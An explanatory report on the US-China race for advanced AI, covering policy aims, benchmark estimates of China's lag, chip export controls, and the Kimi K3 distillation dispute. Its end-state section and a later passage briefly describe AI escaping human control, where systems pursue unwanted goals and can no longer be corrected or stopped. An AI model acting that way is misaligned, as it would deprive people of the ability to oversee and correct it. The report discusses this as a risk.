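# Where the US-China race to develop advanced AI is heading

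## What are the United States and China racing toward?

The companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence are based in the United States and China. The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI). These companies compete at home as well as abroad. Both governments support them with money, contracts and rules. The American government also works directly against China through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. It has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds since 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). In a working paper for the Hoover Institution,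 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks that nobody meaningfully regulates either.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it produces useful output. Training takes compute, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips, and so does each use of the finished model. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own service. An open-weight model, or open model, has published weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American models are mostly closed. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba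 and Moonshot AI have published many of theirs, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025) judge in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, that these companies set the world standard for open models. A developer can also copy a stronger model's abilities cheaply by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", and The Straits Times reports that Beijing calls the accusation unfounded.

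In most American accounts, the two countries are racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. Once AI can do the research that improves AI, each generation can help build a better one sooner, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

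Governments care who builds advanced AI first because it might give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two routes to such a lead. A superintelligence might find cyberattacks that cripple an adversary's command and control, or it might improve itself until the laboratory or state that holds it has a scientific lead nobody can close. The article is skeptical that either route would work against China in practice.

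Nobody has agreed on what counts as winning the race. Anyone could understand and check the goal "Put a man on the moon," as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* pointed out in July 2025, but no two AI companies define "smart" the same way, and governments have trouble defining it too.

### Washington's two ideas of winning

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the commission made 32 recommendations and described AGI as matching or beating human abilities across all cognitive domains. That is a much higher bar than "most tasks", and would make the goal of the race close to what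 other people call superintelligence.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day of the report that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Congress did not rush to act. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman (2025) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not significantly influenced military or industrial policy. They wrote that most people in those fields still wanted a general technological lead over China and had no particular plan for superintelligence.

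Senior officials under President Biden had nevertheless come to see AI this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that spread through Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would keep the advantage for good. Anyone who held all three had a strong reason to slow China down by any available means. The obvious way was to restrict its access to chips, which China could not make as well as the companies that supplied the United States.

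Donald Trump continued the race but changed its goal. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. In its foreword, which TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan proposed more practical measures: removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for data centres and other infrastructure, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws, buying more AI for government, above all for the Department of Defense, and getting other countries to adopt American technology.

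David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the notion of imminent AGI as "a distraction". On this view, the contest resembles the competition to sell telephone networks or operating systems to other countries, and it has no fixed end point.

These two ideas lead to different policies, most visibly on chips. An official who thinks the first country to reach AGI wins everything sees selling advanced chips to China as arming an opponent, while one who measures the race by market share sees it as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. The Trump administration has leaned toward selling, and has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 model to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as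 a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

On 13 September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The slogan fits either idea of victory, which may be part of its appeal. It is hard to read as a plan to build superintelligence first, since Trump was also denying that such systems posed much danger. In the same month he rejected a call for new guardrails from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and described Amodei's warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax".

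The companies are less ambiguous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Amodei both argue that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones do. The argument also serves their commercial interests. OpenAI has used it to oppose rules on training with copyrighted material, and Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in the company's submission to the government on the Action Plan, with at least one in every policy proposal. According to the New Yorker, Altman was already warning American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which he said OpenAI could match only with billions of dollars of public money. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch. People with a commercial interest can still be right about China, but their claims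 need to be checked against what China's own government has published.

### Beijing's plan for AI

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American worry about an AI race dates from the same year. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan usually known as AI Plus. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney treats it as a continuation of the 2017 strategy.

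China's State Council has told ministries and provinces to use AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its examples include crop breeding, smart tractors, factory design, elder care, health assistants, teaching, urban planning, disaster warnings and processing government paperwork. It wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030, and China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

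These are targets for adoption. The devices include AI-equipped phones, connected cars, home appliances and robots, so a province could meet its share of the 90% without frontier models. Transformer notes that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the same publication that the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. China's top economic planning body has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and a country gains from electricity by using it in its factories rather than by having it first.

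The second half of the State Council's text, after the targets, concerns the supply of AI. The government calls for stronger basic theory, new model architectures, research along several technical paths at once, breakthroughs in AI chips, and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also wants more "patient capital" and "strategic capital" for the field, and it wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security". A government determined to reach the frontier would call for all of this, but so would one that only wanted cheap, useful AI that didn't depend on American suppliers, so the text alone doesn't show which goal the government has.

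China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". AI Plus, released seven months earlier, had not mentioned the subject. Transformer reads the new wording as cautious and uncommitted, and adds that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than the English phrase. Both points seem fair, but including AGI in the country's main planning document is still a shift toward official interest in it, even if a small one.

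The State Council's attitude to openness is better evidence that Beijing is racing toward a different goal. The Council describes AI as an "international public good", promises to help poorer countries build their own capacity, and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. A government that expected the first owner of superintelligence to rule the world would have little reason to help everyone else get close to building it. A less generous reading is that a country in second place releases open models to win users and influence, but that too requires wide adoption, which secrecy would prevent.

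Chinese officials dislike how Americans talk about AI competition. They called Amodei's September essay "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition", according to The Straits Times. Edemilson Paraná (2026) criticizes the race metaphor in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion column published that month in Beijing Review, a state-run magazine. He argues that innovation does not happen within isolated countries, because it draws on universities, supply chains and open-source projects that cross borders. He also thinks the metaphor is self-fulfilling. If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both, even if neither wants to escalate. A signed column in a state magazine carries less weight than a ministry statement, and China would benefit if Washington took the advice and relaxed its export controls.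 Paraná calls the rivalry real and expects it to continue, but he rejects the picture of a single track with one winner.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of frontier AI, has taken the case against the race story furthest, in a book chapter titled "The most dangerous fiction". In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and to a significant degree remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but he writes that the strong version of the story is promoted almost exclusively in the West, often by people who stand to gain from it through investments or lighter regulation. The race to AGI that does exist is between companies, mostly American ones.

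Rendall and colleagues wrote more cautiously in October 2026 that China is not "obviously talking or behaving", at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They think a real race would be dangerous because one's own side could lose, it could end in war, or humans could lose control of the AI. They therefore want Washington to avoid provoking one.

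Both the Chinese state's actions and its publications support this position. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major state investment in a Manhattan-type project. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not believe AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not suffice. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. A state that seriously meant to build AGI the American way, by feeding more compute to language models, would have to gather its scarce chips in one place, but China's remain spread among competing firms. Several eminent Chinese scientists reject the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, hold that true AGI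 must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, an American lead in language models would matter less.

Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, though the government may not have ordered them to reach it first. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they intend to pursue it. By October 2025, NBC News had run a report under the headline that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence", which Rendall and colleagues list in a footnote as evidence on the other side. Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the leading American ones, according to The Straits Times.

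Transformer judges how hard the two countries are trying by comparing how much money their companies raise and spend. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market flotation combined, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and American companies together are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The difference in scale is real, but this comparison slightly overstates it. Zhipu is a start-up that depends on investors, whereas Alibaba, a retail and cloud computing giant, can pay for data centres out of its own revenue, so Zhipu's fundraising reveals nothing about Alibaba's budget. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of a 1 trillion yuan investment. It also cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons,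 which suggests that the government does not regard AI purely as a better kind of electricity.

From outside, a country that does not want to race would look much like one that lacks the means to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. This is a good explanation of Chinese restraint, but it attributes that restraint to circumstances, which could change. If Chinese firms made or bought enough chips, the laboratories might spend as the Americans do, without any change in their ambitions or in official plans.

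The case for Chinese restraint also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the chapter and co-wrote the article in The Wire China, the Transformer piece draws on a paper he co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues quote the chapter to support their own conclusion. This overlap does not make the group wrong. They cite policies that anyone can look up, and their critics have yet to produce a Chinese document that sets superintelligence as a national goal. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, but one large enough to matter would need quantities of chips and electricity that are difficult to hide.

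The evidence shows only that China's government has no visible crash programme to build superintelligence before the United States does. The American government had no such programme in 2025 either. Nobody had started the Manhattan Project that the commission proposed, the White House was divided over whether AGI was near, and private companies were leading the work. Several Chinese companies profess the same aim as those American ones and pursue it with less money and fewer chips. The two countries therefore differ more in their resources, and in how their leaders talk, than in whether anyone is pursuing that aim. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the story of two states sprinting for world domination is largely an American creation. But the fact that nobody in Beijing has announced a race does not mean that Chinese AI will stay behind or stop short of AGI.

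Even if China is not yet racing, it could start. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration released its Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. American officials can push China to race by describing it as a competitor, and Chinese advances can have the same effect on Washington.

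### Six possible end states

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do next if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, and what good it does to beat a rival and then stand by while it catches up. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) denies that there is a race, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes that the contest can have a single finish line and victor. Even a competition without a finish line leads to an end state, which is a lasting arrangement of who has advanced AI, who controls it and on what terms after the race is over. Six end states cover most of what people hope for or fear.

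- One country dominates. The United States or China gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to set terms for everyone else.
- AI escapes control. People can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted, and it ceases to matter which country built them.
- A few actors hold the frontier. A small number of companies or governments own the most capable systems, and everyone else has access on the owners' terms or not at all.
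- Open models spread everywhere. Anyone can download models at or near the frontier, so no government or company decides who may use advanced AI.
- Deterrence or war. Each power keeps the other from a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage or attack, and if the threats fail, they fight.
- Agreed limits. The two governments, probably with others, accept restrictions on what anyone may build, and each has some means of verification, a way to check that the other keeps its word. The strictest version is a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing AI beyond a stated level.

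Several of these outcomes can exist together. A few companies can have the most advanced models while slightly less capable open models spread, which is roughly the present situation. Two governments that each control a frontier system may deter one another and also sign agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons while still aiming missiles at each other. One country can also dominate while only a few people control AI, since its AI would still belong to a president, an agency, or the shareholders of one or two firms.

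Other pairs of end states exclude each other. If one country can impose its will on all rivals, no rival can deter it, and any limits on AI are ones the winner has chosen. If the most advanced models were open, no country would have a lead it could use to dominate the others, and agreed limits would be almost impossible to enforce, because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Limits could coexist with open models only if they applied to systems much more capable than any already in circulation. War differs from the others because it is temporary, so the end state is whatever arrangement the survivors are left with.

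Loss of control could follow from any of the other outcomes, including a sloppy agreement or a monopoly won by one side. Once control was lost, it would no longer matter in practice who owned the systems or who had deterred whom.

Which end state the world reaches depends largely on four variables. One is the capability gap, which is how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. In 2025, most experts put the American lead at between a few months and a couple of years, according to Axios. A wide gap makes dominance feasible and gives the leader less reason to negotiate. When the gap is narrow, each side thinks it could win but also fears losing, which could push them either to rush development or to make a deal.

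The value of a lead measured in months depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to build superintelligence first than second. If a laboratory is six months ahead and AI progress continues at an ordinary pace, its rival will have the same abilities half a year later, and the leader will have gained some extra sales. If an intelligence explosion takes place within those six months, the leader might end them with defences and weapons that the rival can never match. Washington's two ideas of winning rest on different views of this advantage. Those who want to sell American technology everywhere expect ordinary progress, while those who wanted a Manhattan Project feared an intelligence explosion that would leave the loser permanently behind.

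A lead in AI is useful only until others can copy it. Published research, distillation, theft, engineers who change jobs and open weights all shorten the time that takes. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Fast spread of capabilities makes a world of open models more likely, and makes both monopoly and agreed limits less likely. Export controls, secrecy and closed models slow the spread, which keeps power with whoever is ahead.

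The value of winning the race also depends on how hard AI is to control. If developers can reliably make a superintelligence do what they intend, being first is worth something, and the two countries have a reason to compete. If they can't, the country that wins is merely the first to lose control. Both governments would then have an interest in stopping short of that point, and they could see this without trusting each other, as long as they believed the danger was real. But in September 2026 the American president was calling the danger a hoax, and Chinese officials were calling it fearmongering.

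## How far apart are the two countries, and is the gap closing?

Estimates of the American lead in AI models, all made in 2026, run from about five weeks to eight months. Most of that spread comes from differences in method. The United States is more clearly ahead in chips and capital, while China has the advantage in electricity. Washington is trying to use its lead in chips to protect its lead in models, and people disagree about whether that will work.

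### How test scores become months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, merges dozens of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does something similar. Both borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. As CAISI (2026) explains in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

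P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's capability equals the difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. A statistical program finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, and the capability values become the models' scores. Epoch's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar capability.

Plotting the scores against release dates shows when an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) made this comparison for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which OpenAI had released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

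This is the backward-looking gap, which is what most published figures measure. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 with an estimated score of 161, and scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months later. This forecast is less certain than a backward-looking figure, but it is more relevant to a government that wants to know how long a lead will last.

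Other measurements include an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, which it weights by hand, mostly toward coding and tasks that AI agents carry out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate score for cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.AI released in June, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Some of these compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons are nearly the same because the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese.

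| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
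| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months, or 4 on cyber |
| NDTV on UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further than any of these and declared the gap "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), it put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch, however, counts no Chinese model at the frontier at any point since 2023. The two use different tests, and a percentage lead is a poor measure of how many months separate the countries. On Epoch's index, a deficit of 8 points is only 5% of a top score of about 160. But Epoch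 AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal almost seven months of progress.

Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because a follower can cut its delay and remain just as far behind in what its models can do. Epoch's four-month lag for open models came with an average deficit of the same 8 points. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026, so a four-month delay left a larger gap in capability than it once had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the lag is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now". He puts that model at least four and probably six months behind.

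It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's estimate of China's lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, which is evidence that China is catching up. On Epoch's index, however, K3 scored almost exactly what the trend in earlier Chinese models predicted, and the two countries' trend lines do not converge.

### Why the real gap may be wider than the scores

Developers choose which test results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models that were then two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, included some that are not public, and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference was largest on tests that nobody could have prepared for. V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite working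 programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all its tests, CAISI put the two models 460 points apart, which means GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

GLM-5.2 repeated the pattern two months later. Z.AI placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But it scored 42% on PortBench, which CAISI judged significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Questions from public tests can end up in training data, and a company can train hard on the kinds of tasks in well-known tests. Either would raise a model's score more than its underlying ability.

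Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. It ranked first for front-end web code by human preference, ahead of models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had launched 37 days earlier. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole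 attack in one of ten attempts.

CAISI is an American agency, but its conduct counts against the suspicion that it favours American models. It fixed its tests beforehand, shared the K3 evaluation with the British, and gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.AI that raised its mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Switching off the closed models' outer safeguards did favour the American models in the cyber tests. That is the right way to compare what each country has, but ordinary customers get a weaker tool because the safeguards stay on for them.

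Benchmarks also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even better systems in July, partly out of legal caution about cyber risks. The analyst also thinks that American labs' more thorough safety testing hides perhaps another month of their lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so not all of this hidden lead can be added to the measured gap.

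The gap matters little to many users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese companies can compete well for customers worldwide with models that are half a year behind but cheaper.

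### Chips, money and electricity

Compute limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments its researchers can run, and how many copies of the finished model can work at once. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how much research, programming or hacking those models do. Benchmarks do not measure this difference, which is the main reason to think that the United States is further ahead than a comparison of their models would suggest.

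JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls hardware leadership the clearest and most consequential American advantage in the competition. The exact size of that lead is hard to measure because, as the bank's analysts point out, neither the governments nor the companies have a reason to disclose their progress or shortages. China's total is even harder to count because some of its chips are smuggled or rented.

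China's best hope of closing the hardware gap is Huawei, which designs AI chips to rival Nvidia's and relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei chips. If so, Chinese hardware is already good enough to train a model about eight months behind the frontier, though one model is little evidence of how many such chips China can make.

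American companies also have far more capital, an advantage JPMorganChase calls overwhelming. The bank cites an estimate that they spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. But the productivity gains that would justify this spending have not yet appeared in the wider economy, and the bank reports worries about a bubble. A collapse in investors' confidence would hurt American laboratories more than Chinese ones, because the American strategy depends on spending at this scale. The American lead is smaller in the number of notable models. According to Caixin Global (2026)'s summary of the Stanford report, the United States produced 50 and China 30, while China led in scientific publications and robots.

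China has more electricity to spare than the US, and JPMorganChase says its lead is widening. Abundant electricity partly makes up for inferior chips, since a company can run more of them and accept a bigger power bill. It can't replace chips altogether, so China's surplus will be worth most if Huawei and SMIC, or American suppliers, can supply enough chips to fill its data centres. The bank concludes that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

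### Five ways around a chip ban

The US export controls of October 2022, which Washington tightened a year later, restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture them, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The limit on purchases reduces the compute that Chinese companies have now, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment are meant to stop them from making up the difference later.

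Some chips reach China legally. Nvidia may sell H200s there under licence, but Blackwell, the next generation, remains banned. Each H200 adds to Chinese compute and narrows the gap, but the ban keeps American companies a generation ahead. At his November summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump again seemed keen to separate the most sophisticated chips from the less advanced ones that American companies may go on selling, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

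Smugglers bring other chips into China. In 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. He has pleaded not guilty. The Straits Times also reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain Nvidia's advanced chips.

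Chinese companies may also have used subsidiaries abroad. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a news report on the ChinaTechNews site, describes an American inquiry into whether they obtained advanced chips this way, and a May memo that reaffirmed the ban on selling them Blackwell chips. Renting chips abroad is simpler, since a company in Beijing can pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its training job and receive the finished model over the internet. BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover this, because nobody ships the customer any hardware, software or technology.

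Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a company use fewer chips because it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Distillation narrows the gap but is unlikely to put a company ahead, because it depends on someone else having built a better model first.

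### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against foreign companies that steal American technology. He also claimed that officials were finding the "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Moonshot did not respond publicly, and Beijing denied the allegations.

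Fable 5 had been on the market for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so some experts doubt that distilling it could have been the main source of K3's abilities, Hamit reports. Moonshot could still have used distillation late in training. Mowshowitz thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. He gives more weight to K3's size of 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice that of DeepSeek V4. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak cyber results. That would make sense if Fable's safeguards blocked most requests for attack code, leaving Moonshot little to copy.

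The allegation about chips matters more for the future of the gap. If it is true, Moonshot built the best Chinese model of the summer with American hardware, so the model does not show what a Chinese laboratory can do without it. It would also mean that the export controls leak and that Moonshot still needed the chips they were supposed to block.

### The rules of November 2026

Four months later the American government moved to restrict China's access to rented computing. The move followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

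The rule, which BIS released on 16 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of a chip's capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

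Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot split a large job among connected sites to avoid the rule. Someone could perhaps still rent several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, but these would be of limited use for training a frontier model, which needs its chips to work closely together. A Chinese company also cannot pay somebody else to do the training, because the rule covers remote access used to train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that starts using them for restricted customers must get permission.

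Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the end customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. US-based companies are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the full effect will not appear before mid-February 2027.

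An uncertain legal basis and difficult enforcement could weaken the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The bill has passed the House but is not yet law, which gives a company that challenges the rule an obvious argument. Enforcement depends heavily on suppliers asking data centres who their customers are, and on the data centres answering truthfully.

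Finally, politics could weaken the rule. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but according to its own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Trump suggested that Commerce may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Beijing has threatened countermeasures and controls minerals that American industry needs. The trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027, and a president who wants to extend it could relax the rule as part of a deal.

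### Do the controls protect the American lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the one thing China cannot quickly produce for itself. Chinese developers have talent, published research and plenty of electricity, so extra chips would turn almost directly into better models. Moonshot allegedly went to great lengths to get Blackwell chips, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips to bet everything on scale. Both points support the argument. Mowshowitz thinks it is suicidal to respond to each strong Chinese model by selling China the hardware to build a stronger one.

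Opponents reply that a ban on American chips gives Huawei a protected home market and every Chinese laboratory a reason to help it improve. American AI companies add that lost sales reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. China's latest Five-Year Plan prioritizes self-reliance in semiconductors, and DeepSeek's reported use of Huawei chips suggests that Chinese companies are acting on it. Controls also invite retaliation, and JPMorganChase's analysts observe that China's hold on critical minerals has exposed the limits of a policy of denying it technology.

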